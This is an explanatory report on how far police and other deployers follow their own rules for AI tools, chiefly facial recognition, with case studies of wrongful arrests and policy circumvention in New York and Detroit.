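# Local use policies for AI: how far the rules written by police forces, agencies and employers are followed

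## What a local use policy is, and the search it governs

A local use policy is a set of rules an organisation writes for how its staff use an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Police forces write them for facial recognition, employers for chatbots, and judges for the drafting tools in their chambers. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer, to distinguish it from the developer that built the system and the vendor that sold it.

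These policies matter more as general-purpose AI spreads. A large language model serves so many tasks that its maker cannot foresee them all, and can hardly write rules for the ones it doesn't foresee. Much of the job of limiting use therefore falls to the deployer, whose rules work only as far as its staff follow them. Police facial recognition is a good place to look for evidence on whether staff follow such rules, because American police have used it since 2001.

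### Three layers of restraint

Suppose a detective uploads a shop camera's picture of a thief's face to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a name. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, which is a model safeguard. Even if the model would answer, the vendor terms, which are the conditions in the supplier's contract, may forbid customers to identify strangers from photographs. If the contract allows the request, her department's local use policy may require her to record a case number, have a trained colleague check the answer, and find other evidence before she arrests anyone.

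A safeguard takes effect when a detective makes a request, whatever the detective intends. A vendor can enforce its terms only if it learns what its customer is doing. A local policy depends on the department to enforce it on its own staff, often in cases the department badly wants to solve.

The first two layers provide little restraint in face-search software, which is built to identify people and cannot detect an improper request. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, point out that any photograph put through such a search produces a top-ranked face, even if the person has no picture in the collection. The software has one technical limit, a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a possible match, but the deployer usually controls it. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported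 that British police chiefs ordered a higher threshold in 2024 after tests showed more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

Vendors mostly offer advice. *Should I immediately make an arrest when I get a match?*, in Police Magazine, advises against doing so. It says three to five colleagues should check the comparison, and the agency must establish grounds for arrest by other means. Vendors also can't count on customers to install improvements. Biometric Update, a trade publication, noted that Britain's Police National Database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's face-matching software when the company had reached version 5.9.

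### From photograph to arrest

Retrospective facial recognition means searching stored photographs after an event to identify someone. Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use* summarises a study by Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law, who found that most American agencies follow much the same steps.

An investigator first picks a probe image, the photograph of the unknown person, and a gallery to search, such as booking photographs or driver's licences. Officers may then edit the probe. Garvie describes them blurring pixels in a poor picture, or using 3D modelling to supply features the camera missed. Virginia State Police's *Model Facial Recognition Technology Policy* (2025), a template for agencies across the state, limits this editing. Under it, examiners search with the unedited picture first, and if they enhance a copy,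 they must still judge any resemblance against the original. They also may not search with a sketch, an AI-generated rendering or a photograph of someone who only looks like the suspect.

The software converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the faces with the highest scores form the candidate list. The length of the list depends on the score threshold and how many faces the operator asks for. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes an investigational mode, which gives human examiners perhaps dozens of faces to work through, from an identification mode, which uses a high threshold to keep the list very short. Police lists can be much longer. The search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs and produced 243 candidates, from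 which the examiner chose the ninth (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*).

In the human confirmation step, an analyst compares the candidates with the probe by eye and either rejects them all or passes one on as an investigative lead, a suggestion about whom to look into. The investigator then needs corroboration, meaning evidence that links the person to the crime independently of the match, such as stolen goods in the suspect's home. An arrest should follow only if the investigator finds such evidence.

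In live facial recognition, a camera in a public place captures everyone who passes, and software compares each face in real time with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Nearby officers receive an alert about a possible match and decide on the spot whether to stop the person. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) cites a test with a watchlist of 10,000 images, far fewer than a national gallery holds. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, live systems scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, while police ran 252,798 retrospective searches. Virginia's model policy permits retrospective searches but forbids any connection to live video.

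### Why a match is only a lead

The false match rate is the chance that the software will score photographs of two different people above the threshold. A rate of 1 in 100,000 may be safe for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison, but a search makes one comparison for every photograph in the gallery. With 10 million photographs, the expected number of false matches is 10,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 100. If the police have never photographed the thief, the search will still return about 100 other people.

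NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one stranger as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of photographs in the gallery. In the example, this is practically certain. Reducing the chance to about 1 in 100 would require a false match rate of 1 in a billion. Current software is much more accurate than the example assumes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) puts modern false match rates below 1 in a million on good images, with fewer than 1% of true matches missed. At 1 in a million, a search of the same gallery still returns about ten strangers. The formula does not fit every product. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms work differently, and some hold false positives steady as the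 gallery grows.

Vendors and police can truthfully quote far more flattering figures, because accuracy looks very different when the person is in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software on a gallery of about 180,000 images. When the person was there, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. When the person was absent, the result depended on the threshold:

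| Threshold | Person present: search finds them | Person absent: search returns a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |

An investigator rarely knows whether the person she is looking for is in the gallery. Suppose police make 1,000 searches and the wanted person is in the gallery for 100 of them. At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 searches would find the right person and about 24 would return only strangers. At 0.70, about 293 would return only strangers, nearly three times the number of correct finds. Real conditions are also harder than the test, which used mostly sharp, well-posed photographs. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images. That is roughly a hundred times as many as the test used.

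### What a policy contains

The United States had no uniform rules on face recognition when the Office of Justice Programs' *Face Recognition Policy Development Template* (2017) offered agencies a framework for writing their own. About a dozen states now set legal conditions on its use, according to Police1, a news site for police officers, and some of them tie those conditions to a statewide policy. Virginia's model policy is one of these and has all the usual parts.

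The policy authorises fourteen uses, including identifying someone reasonably suspected of a crime and identifying a dead person. Its prohibited uses include tracking an identified person through public space in real time. It also restricts who may search. Operators need specialised training, and an outside agency needs a formal agreement and a case number before it can request a search. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Facial Recognition* policy similarly applies to staff who may request a search as well as those with direct access.

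The Virginia text requires a trained examiner to compare the faces, but calls for a second examiner to review the result only "when feasible". Under its corroboration rule, a result does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, and officers may not put it in an affidavit. New York's police have a comparable rule that the investigator needs "other corroborating evidence" (NYPD, 2026).

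The remaining parts of the policy are for checking whether staff obeyed the others. Logs record the user, the time, the case number, the probe image and the justification. Audits must be random so that staff cannot predict them, but the agency sets the interval and may appoint its own auditor. Sanctions range from loss of access to prosecution. An operator who violates the policy or runs a search for an unauthorised reason commits a Class 3 misdemeanour. Because that offence is aimed at operators, it may not cover a detective who treats a lead as proof but has never operated the system.

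### Breach, circumvention and silence

A breach means doing something the policy forbids or skipping a step it requires. Examples are an officer looking up a neighbour out of curiosity and a detective arresting someone on the match alone. Departing from the usual procedure is not always a breach. Virginia State Police allow deviations in an emergency if a supervisor approves them and someone records the reason, but the requirements for a trained examiner, logs and audits still apply, as does the rule that a match is only a lead.

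Circumvention means getting a forbidden result in a way that the policy does not cover or that its auditors do not see. If a department bars its officers from searching and one of them asks a friend in the next county to run the picture, the department's log will not show the search. Whether the officer has also breached the policy depends on its wording. A ban on "using" the software may not cover his request, but a ban on requesting or receiving results would.

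Sometimes a rule leaves out too much for anyone to tell whether an officer followed it. The worst case is corroboration, the additional evidence needed to support a match. Garvie found that few if any policies or training materials specify how much of this evidence is enough, or how independent of the search it must be. A detective may put the matched person's photo in a lineup, have the witness identify that person, and sincerely believe that she has complied.

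There is good reason to doubt that such a lineup is independent evidence. Argueta and colleagues had 104 participants learn a face and then look for it among six photographs. In some lineups, the software's closest lookalike replaced the person they had learned. Participants picked the lookalike in about 8% of trials when he came from a gallery of 500 photographs, and in about 20% when he came from one of 24,000. Because the software selects for resemblance, it tends to pick strangers whom a witness is likely to mistake for the culprit. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, has asked the state's police to write into their policy that a lineup after a search does not count as independent evidence. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 goes further and bars a lineup after a facial recognition identification unless other evidence already points to the suspect.

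### Counting compliance

A compliance rate is the number of times staff followed a rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. The denominator is usually harder to get, and it changes from rule to rule. For a rule that limits the purposes of a search, it is the number of searches; for one that requires human confirmation, the number of searches that produced candidates; and for one that requires corroboration, the number of arrests that followed a lead.

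The error rate for facial recognition depends heavily on the denominator. According to POST, London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, or about 1 in 200. As a share of all the faces scanned, those ten errors come to 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000. Both figures are correct, but the first would matter more to someone officers have just stopped.

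Known failures cannot give a rate without a denominator. Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup after a facial recognition search, but nobody knows how many such lineups police have held. Virginia's model policy partly fills this gap by requiring agencies to count their searches, the searches that returned candidates, the leads that examiners offered and the cases that those leads closed. It does not require them to count arrests or to record whether anyone corroborated a lead before an arrest. An agency could therefore report every required figure and still be unable to say how often its officers obeyed the most important rule, which is to corroborate a lead before arresting anyone.

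Missing records can make compliance look higher than it is, because they are unlikely to be missing at random. An officer running an improper search has a motive to keep it out of the log. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 logged searches and finds that 990 followed the rules, a rate of 99%. If staff ran another 200 improper searches on a system the auditor never saw, the true rate is 990 out of 1,200, or 82.5%. Entries in the log can also be incomplete. If there is no note of a required review, the reviewer may have skipped it or only failed to record it, so the auditor can honestly give only a range, with every gap counted as a breach at one end and none at the other.

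Some deployers have not known which systems their staff were using. In 2021 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at fourteen federal agencies that used outside facial recognition systems in criminal investigations and found that only one knew which systems its employees used. Officials at another had to poll their staff to find out, a GAO director said, according to ExecutiveGov. GAO told the other thirteen to start keeping track. By June 2022, three had done so, according to Biometric Update.

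## New York: two required reviews and an outside inspector

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used facial recognition since 2011. Under its policy, a second examiner must check a possible match and a supervisor must then approve it before a detective hears of it. City law also requires an outside inspector to check every year whether the department follows its published rules on surveillance. The inspector could not carry out the check in 2022. A report in November 2026 gave some figures, but published accounts disagree about what the most important one means.

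### The rules of February 2026

The NYPD issued its current policy on 4 February 2026. It permits a search for six purposes:

- to identify someone whom police have a basis to believe has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime
- to identify a missing person, a crime victim or a witness
- to identify a dead person
- to identify someone who is incapacitated or otherwise unable to say who they are
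- to identify someone under arrest who has no valid identification, withholds it or appears to be using a false one
- to mitigate an imminent threat to health or public safety, such as an active terrorist plot

The first purpose is broad because it sets no minimum for how serious the crime must be. One case described below began with a complaint of public lewdness.

A detective who wants a search must submit the probe image with a case or complaint number. Only trained facial recognition investigators may operate the software. One of them checks the request against the six permitted purposes and searches the department's photo repository, which holds arrest and parole photographs of people charged with a crime, except those from sealed arrests. The investigator may brighten, crop or rotate the probe image but may not materially alter it.

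The investigator then compares each candidate with the probe by eye, feature by feature, from the hairline to scars and tattoos. If one appears to match, the detective who asked for the search runs a background check on that person. Other facial recognition investigators review the comparison, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep looking. After approval, a "possible match report" goes into the case file with a warning that the match is not probable cause. The detective must still find corroboration before making an arrest. Unlike Virginia's model policy, New York's makes no exception to the review by other investigators.

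The policy is less specific about how to prove that these steps were followed. It does not require staff to record who carried out the peer review or when the supervisor approved the match. Supervisors must inspect areas with computers at least once a shift, but these inspections cannot show them whether anyone reviewed an earlier match. Commanders or internal affairs officers may ask for an audit of computer activity, but the policy sets no schedule for checking past searches against the rules.

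The Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives and the Deputy Commissioner of Intelligence and Counterterrorism must all approve any search of photographs outside the repository, in a specific case and for a reason they can state. The previous version of the policy, from November 2023, had "or" instead of "and", so any one of the three could approve a search alone. That version was in force for the searches the inspector counted in 2025 and when Trevis Williams was arrested that April.

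### What the disclosure law requires

New York's city council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act in June 2020. It requires the NYPD to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology, describing what the technology can do, the rules for using it, who outside the department receives the data and how the department audits itself. For a new technology, the department must publish a draft at least 90 days before officers start using it.

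The Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD is part of the city's Department of Investigation. The Act also requires this office to assess each year whether the police follow their policies when using these technologies, describe any known or suspected violations, and recommend changes.

The NYPD can meet its duty to disclose its rules while breaking them. If its published policy requires a supervisor to approve every match but supervisors approve only half, the policy still contains the section on rules that the law demands. An inspector can check disclosure by reading the policy, but needs search records, approvals and case files to check whether officers follow it.

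The inspector has twice found that the NYPD largely complied with disclosure requirements. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) reached this finding about the issuing of the NYPD's 36 policies. The report of 17 November 2026 also found that the NYPD largely complies with the Act, according to *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, an article in The Chief, a New York labour newspaper.

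Other accounts are harsher. Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) stated that the Department of Investigation had found the NYPD's compliance inconsistent. Both descriptions can be fair. In the 2022 report, the inspector accepted that the policies covered the required topics but objected that the NYPD had grouped related technologies under single policies. The inspector reads the law as requiring one policy for each technology. Grouping also lets the department add a new tool to an existing category and start using it without notifying the public. The NYPD replied that tools with the same function do not need separate policies.

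The same inspector also found that the department's drone use differed from its published policy. The department had expanded its flights without following its supervision procedures or its stated chain of command, according to a review reported by amNewYork.

### Why the 2022 audit failed

The inspector tried in 2022 to do the audit the law required and concluded that it was impracticable. Much of the text in the 36 policies was boilerplate. Policies for quite different technologies used nearly identical sentences about who could see data and how long the police kept it, without naming the agencies that could receive the data or making the retention periods clear. An inspector cannot check whether officers shared data only with permitted agencies if the policy does not list them.

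The inspector also examined what records existed for facial recognition. NYPD staff reached the software through a portal belonging to a federal programme against drug trafficking, the New York/New Jersey High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTA). The police kept each request, the original probe image, any altered copy used in a search and the report sent to the detective. HIDTA held the details of each round of searching, including the software's similarity ratings for the faces. An auditor looking for searches unrelated to any investigation would have to ask HIDTA for the search history, and HIDTA decided how long to keep it and in what form.

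According to the NYC Department of Investigation, the NYPD said it could audit its searches, but it had no policy of doing so. It also had no written policy for comparing faces, although its staff described a process that included human reviewers and some internal oversight. The steps in the 2026 policy are therefore an improvement on 2022, when an auditor would have had no written procedure to check the examiners' work against.

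The NYPD documented image editing even less. Model practice at the time was to make changes in a fixed order, starting with cropping and rotation, and to run a new search at set points before altering the face itself. The NYPD reported no guidelines on the type, order or number of edits. Its staff used Microsoft Paint and Adobe Photoshop, and no rule required them to turn on Photoshop's edit history. They saved the edited picture without a list of the changes. An inspector who suspected that heavy editing had led to a wrong match could see that the two pictures differed but could not reconstruct the edits.

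The NYPD's facial recognition policy cited an unnamed federal study as evidence that human review could correct the software's errors. When the inspector asked for the study, the department pointed to one by NIST. The inspector read it and found that it excluded human accuracy from its scope.

The inspector searched the complaints that the Department of Investigation received in 2021 and found none alleging a violation of a surveillance policy. That is weak evidence of compliance, because a person whose face appears on a candidate list usually cannot find out.

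Two of the 2022 report's fifteen recommendations dealt directly with facial recognition. One was to set written limits on changes to probe images. The 2026 policy does this, but it does not require a log of edits. The other was to audit the unit that runs the searches periodically, under a written procedure. The published policy still provides only for audits on request.

### What the inspector counted in 2026

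The November 2026 report examined the facial recognition policy and how the department had used the technology. According to The Chief, it found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The first public figures on how often staff had skipped a required review came out with the report.

In 2025 the Facial Identification Section, which handles detectives' requests, ran about 26,000 analyses, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). A different unit, with approval, asked the federal border agency, Customs and Border Protection, almost 100 times to search photographs outside the department's collection. CaraComp sells face-comparison software, and its post relays Biometric Update's coverage of the report.

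Staff made those requests under the policy's exception, at a rate of about one for every 260 analyses by the section. The count excludes any outside searches that officers obtained by other means, as a detective did in the Ahmed case described below.

Two CaraComp posts disagree about which unit ran the 26,000 searches, but both connect the missing supervisor's reviews with the Intelligence Division. The later post says that about 8,700 searches by the division, or about a third, went ahead without the review. The earlier one, *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), drew on the local news site Patch and attributed all 26,000 searches to the division.

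The figure of a third of the Intelligence Division's searches is better supported than the figure of 8,700, which is doubtful. Someone probably took a third of the other unit's total of 26,000, which is 8,667. The 8,700 figure would be correct only if the division had itself run about 26,000 searches.

The department's overall record depends heavily on whether the missing reviews were spread across all searches or confined to the Intelligence Division. If 8,700 of 26,000 searches lacked review, staff skipped the step in 33% of all cases. If instead the Intelligence Division ran 900 searches in addition to the section's 26,000, and a third of those 900 lacked review, the total would be 300, or about 1% of all searches. The department would then have a serious problem in one unit, and the figures would not be evidence of a problem in the section, which ran most of the searches.

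Even within the division, the rate of breach may not be a third. Under the 2026 text, a supervisor approves a possible match candidate, so a search that produces none needs no approval, although the policy separately requires staff to discuss every use of the technology with a supervisor. Counting breaches of the approval rule would require knowing how many candidates the division passed to detectives and how many of those a supervisor had approved. Some reviews may also be missing from the records.

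The report also found a different kind of breach, in the photographs investigators chose to search with. According to CaraComp's earlier post, they broke department policy by using publicly available photographs of high-profile people as stand-ins for suspects. Such a search looks for people who resemble the celebrity. If the celebrity looks only roughly like the suspect, the candidates may look even less like the suspect, and carefully comparing them with the celebrity's photograph will not reveal the mistake.

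None of these figures shows how many matches were wrong, and the NYPD may not have known. Amnesty International and the campaign group S.T.O.P. analysed more than 2,700 documents from the department. Amnesty reported that the police stopped tracking accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rate too high.

### Trevis Williams and the second search

In April 2025 police arrested Trevis Williams for allegedly exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. (He is not the Robert Williams whose arrest in Michigan was discussed earlier.) Williams told CBS New York that the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he himself is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in custody.

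Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter of 25 August asking the inspector to investigate, gives the fullest account of the search. Legal Aid is New York's largest group of public defenders and represented Williams, so it writes as an advocate, but it bases its account on the police's own case records.

A detective sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match, and she recorded that result. A few hours later she filed another report saying that she was uploading a possible match from the section. The case management system showed that the match had come from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. An auditor who read only the detective's report would have wrongly credited the match to the Facial Identification Section.

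Legal Aid does not know how the second unit succeeded after the first had failed. The second unit may have altered the image or searched other photographs. The letter says there is reason to believe that the unit has sometimes used HIDTA's photographs. If it did so in this case without approval from one of the three senior officials, it broke the policy. If it searched the ordinary repository, the second attempt may have been permissible, since the 2026 policy does not specify which unit must run a search or whether one unit may search again after another finds no match.

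Searching again is risky even when the rules allow it, because each search with a new edit or a new set of photographs gives the software another chance to return the wrong person. A reviewer who sees only the last search will not know that colleagues rejected the candidates from the first.

It is also unclear whether anyone in the Special Activities Unit did the two required reviews. Legal Aid Society (2025), in a press release about the letter, accused the unit of failing to document its use of the technology properly. The inspector later reported missing supervisor reviews in the same division for the same year, which makes the accusation more plausible but does not establish what happened in this case.

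The policy then tells a detective to find evidence that supports the match, but it gives no instruction about evidence that contradicts it. The letter says that police relied on the match and on an identification procedure that it calls unnecessarily suggestive. The lineup experiments described earlier give reason to doubt such an identification. The height difference, which did not depend on the software, was evidence against the match.

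The department replied, according to Particle.news' *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful Arrest*, that it does not make arrests based solely on facial recognition. Its policy states that it never has. Both statements could be true of Williams's arrest, because police also had the result of the identification procedure. But neither addresses what made the arrest unsafe, which is that this result may not have been independent of the match.

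Prosecutors dropped the charges in July, after phone data indicated that Williams had been elsewhere. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, said prosecutors had continued the case after the defence presented evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. Legal Aid says his arrest is one of seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition that it has seen in five years. That count is a minimum, because it includes only cases that reached Legal Aid.

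### Zuhdi Ahmed and the fire marshal's search

Police arrested Zuhdi Ahmed, a 21-year-old pre-medical student at the City University of New York, in connection with a pro-Palestinian protest. They had identified him through a search that their own policy restricted and that a city fire department employee had run.

The search used Clearview AI, a service that compares a face with photographs collected from social media and other websites. In an email of 3 June 2024, quoted in Legal Aid's letter, a fire marshal told an NYPD detective that he had run a photograph from Crime Stoppers, a public tip programme, "through our facial". He said the search had led to someone who graduated from Ossining High School in 2022, and he attached screenshots. According to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*, the pictures that identified Ahmed came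 from his high school formal, a school play and his graduation. The NYPD's repository would have held none of these pictures.

The marshal then offered to get a driver's licence photograph if the detective could supply a name. The detective sent a name, a date of birth and a licence number, and the marshal replied "Bingo".

Prosecutors charged Ahmed with aggravated harassment in the second degree, a misdemeanour. Judge Valentina Morales of the criminal court dismissed the case in a ruling dated 17 June 2025. She wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not", because police rules did not allow such a wide search. She also stressed the need for transparency when the state gathers and searches information on this scale.

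The detective clearly got around the policy, but it is harder to say whether he broke it. The rule prohibits the "use" of facial recognition on images outside the repository without senior approval, and the emails in Legal Aid's letter mention no approval. But the marshal, who answered to the fire department, operated the software. The detective could argue that he merely received a tip, though he supplied the details for the licence photograph and took part in making the identification. Either way, the police obtained the result that the rule was meant to keep from them. Police in New Orleans, San Francisco and Austin have also had outsiders run restricted searches.

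The 2026 policy raises the number of approvals from one to three but does not clearly prevent detectives from getting facial recognition results through another agency. It still restricts "use" and does not mention asking another agency for a result or accepting one that it offers. The policy states that the department has no agreement with any outside body to run facial recognition searches "on their behalf", but a detective and a fire marshal can exchange emails without one.

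An audit of police searches would probably have missed the fire department's search, and the POST Act requires the police, not the fire department, to publish policies. The emails became public because they came before a judge in a criminal case. If Ahmed had pleaded guilty early on, they might never have come out.

### Recommendations without enforcement

At a council hearing in February 2025, before either case became widely known, Council Member Tiffany Cabán asked whether there had been breaches of protocol in the use of surveillance technology. NYPD Deputy Commissioner Gerber distinguished breaches of computer systems from breaches of policy and conceded that staff had not always followed policies perfectly, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). He said the department takes its policies seriously. After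 the November 2026 report, a spokesperson said the department was reviewing it.

The inspector's report made 17 recommendations. The POST Act only lets the inspector audit and make recommendations, so it is up to the officials who wrote the policy to carry them out. In Detroit, by contrast, a court can enforce the police policy under a legal settlement.

In October 2025 the inspector's office (OIG-NYPD) reviewed how the NYPD had carried out eight of the eleven recommendations it had accepted on another police system, the Criminal Group Database, which lists people whom police associate with gangs. The department still needed to revise the published policy and explain what evidence justified adding someone. The inspector issued thirteen more recommendations, including quarterly internal reviews, and the NYPD responded in January 2026. On a similar timetable, the NYPD would respond on facial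 recognition in February 2027.

People outside city government have had to fight for the records they need to check compliance themselves. *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (Pinto, 2026) describes years of delays, denials and appeals over one request for documents. By October 2026, the police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, risked being held in contempt of court over the dispute.

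## Detroit: a policy that a court can enforce

Detroit agreed in June 2024 to let a federal court enforce its police facial recognition policy, as part of settling a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021 and nine in 2025. There is much less evidence on whether detectives obey the most important rule, which governs what they do after a match.

### Robert Williams and the first policy

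In 2018 a thief took several watches from a Detroit shop. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit officers put his picture in a photo lineup, a set of photographs in which only one person is a suspect, and showed it to a security contractor. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, which represented Williams, the contractor had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same video. The contractor picked Williams, and a detective applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate about these weaknesses.

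In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The city paid $300,000 to settle, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Detroit had bought its facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a specific policy. In January 2019, the police sent a first draft to the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees them (Hicks and White, 2019, *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5*). The final directive took effect on 19 September 2019. It allowed searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, which would have ruled out a search for a shoplifter. It also told investigators to treat a match as a lead, and required three people to approve a match before a detective could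 use it.

In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, the department said that only general policies guided its officers when they arrested Williams, and that it wrote the specific policy after "the incident". That was true of the search, but the arrest came four months after the directive took effect. Evidently nobody had rechecked the leads already in case files.

### Porcha Woodruff's arrest under the new rules

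On 29 January 2023 a man reported that a gunman had stolen his car shortly after he gave a lift to a woman he didn't know. The lead officer took a still of the woman from a petrol station's video and asked for a search, which the policy permitted because carjacking is a form of robbery.

The search produced 73 candidates, and an investigator narrowed them down to one, Porcha Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). All three sign-offs took place, but none caught the mistake. The court record does not show how the investigator ruled out the other 72 people. The probe image was poor, and a hat hid the forehead, eyebrows and hairline of the woman in it.

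The victim picked Woodruff from a lineup the next day. The day after that, the lead officer requested a warrant, which a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved. Police had another lead on the woman. A man they had caught driving the stolen car told them her name was Trinidad and she was his Facebook friend.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her on 16 February. The lead officer saw at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video, but believed herself powerless to disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent the day in custody and then went to hospital with contractions. The charges against her stood until 7 March.

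The officer did not clearly breach the policy, because she had treated the match as a lead and then obtained an eyewitness identification. The Detroit Police Department's *Eyewitness Identification and Lineups* (2022), an order issued six weeks before the carjacking, warned that mistaken eyewitnesses were the factor most often associated with wrongful convictions. It told officers to use "all appropriate investigative steps" as well, but it set no minimum, so an officer could stop after the lineup and believe she had complied.

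Woodruff sued the officer and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause or knowingly misled the magistrate. The judge did not decide whether the search had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's side chose not to argue the point. Her lawyer told Michigan Public that he planned to appeal. A local policy can fill the gap left by the ruling by requiring more evidence before an arrest than the law does.

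### How a lineup confirms a wrong match

When the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, any lead the detective receives points to a different person who resembles the probe image. To build a lineup, an officer adds photographs of five other people, known as fillers, chosen by hand to fit a general description such as age, sex and race. The fillers therefore probably look less like the culprit than the person the software found among millions.

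The witness expects to see the culprit and picks the face that looks most like the culprit. The detective now has a match and an identification that point to the same person. Both arose because this person resembles the culprit, so they are not independent evidence.

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of Woodruff, describes this sequence in all three known wrongful arrests in Detroit that followed a false match. The third was Michael Oliver's. The brief quotes Margaret Kovera, an expert on eyewitnesses, who concluded that Williams very probably looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did. The brief is advocacy, but James White, then the police chief, had already accepted its main point in August 2023, when he said that going straight from a search to a lineup could "taint" the lineup. According to Biometric Update, he also maintained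 that the software had worked as designed.

A calculation illustrates how much evidence the detective loses. Suppose that a lead has a one in four chance of being right, and that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when the culprit is in the lineup. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, an identification raises the chance that the lead is right to 80%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 20% of the time, the chance rises only to 50%. Argueta and colleagues found a rate of roughly 20% with lookalikes from a gallery of 24,000 photographs. The gallery in Woodruff's case held more than five million, according to the ACLU, and a larger gallery is likely to contain closer lookalikes.

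The lineup in Williams's case was even weaker evidence, because the contractor had no memory of the thief and was comparing Williams with the same footage the software had used.

### What the settlement requires

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement and the revised police directives. The central rule forbids a photo lineup based only on a match. A supervisor must first make sure there is reliable evidence, independent of the search, that the person committed the crime. A second rule forbids an arrest or a warrant request based only on a match and a lineup identification. The investigator also needs further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.

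The lineup rule would probably have protected Woodruff. The match was the only evidence police had against her when they prepared the lineup, so a supervisor who applied the rule should have refused. The settlement also bans using the photograph from the search in a lineup, but that would not have helped her, because her lineup already used a different picture and changing the photograph does not remove a person's resemblance to the suspect.

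Other rules answer particular failures in the two cases:

| What went wrong | What the rules now require |
|---|---|
| Williams's witness had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup |
| The lead officer attended Woodruff's lineup | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs, one at a time |
| Woodruff's lineup photograph was eight years old | Lineup photographs must date from around the time of the crime |
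| Both probe images were poor | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list any flaws in their report |
| The magistrate in Williams's case did not learn how weak the match was | Investigators must attach the examiner's report to any warrant request |
| Detroit had not trained officers in the risks, according to the ACLU | Detectives who use the technology must learn its limits, including lower accuracy on darker skin |

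The examiner's report must also state when the matching photograph was taken and how many other photographs of the same person are in the gallery. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) explains that the number of other photographs shows how many pictures of the person the search failed to return. If the gallery has five photographs of someone and only the oldest resembles the probe image, the match is more doubtful.

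The form that commanders sign has boxes for types of supporting evidence, such as a DNA match, phone records or "Witness Statements". A detective could tick "Witness Statements" for a lineup identification, which the directive does not accept as sufficient, and the commanders would have to read the case file to notice.

Police had begun to tighten the rules before the settlement, which made the changes much harder to reverse. A draft revision from August 2023, the month Woodruff's case became widely known, required more supervision and added steps for establishing probable cause. In March 2024 a police presentation to the board described approval by two commanders and the new way of showing photographs.

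### From 136 searches to nine

The figures below for 2021 and 2023 come from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The others come from BridgeDetroit, a local news site.

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

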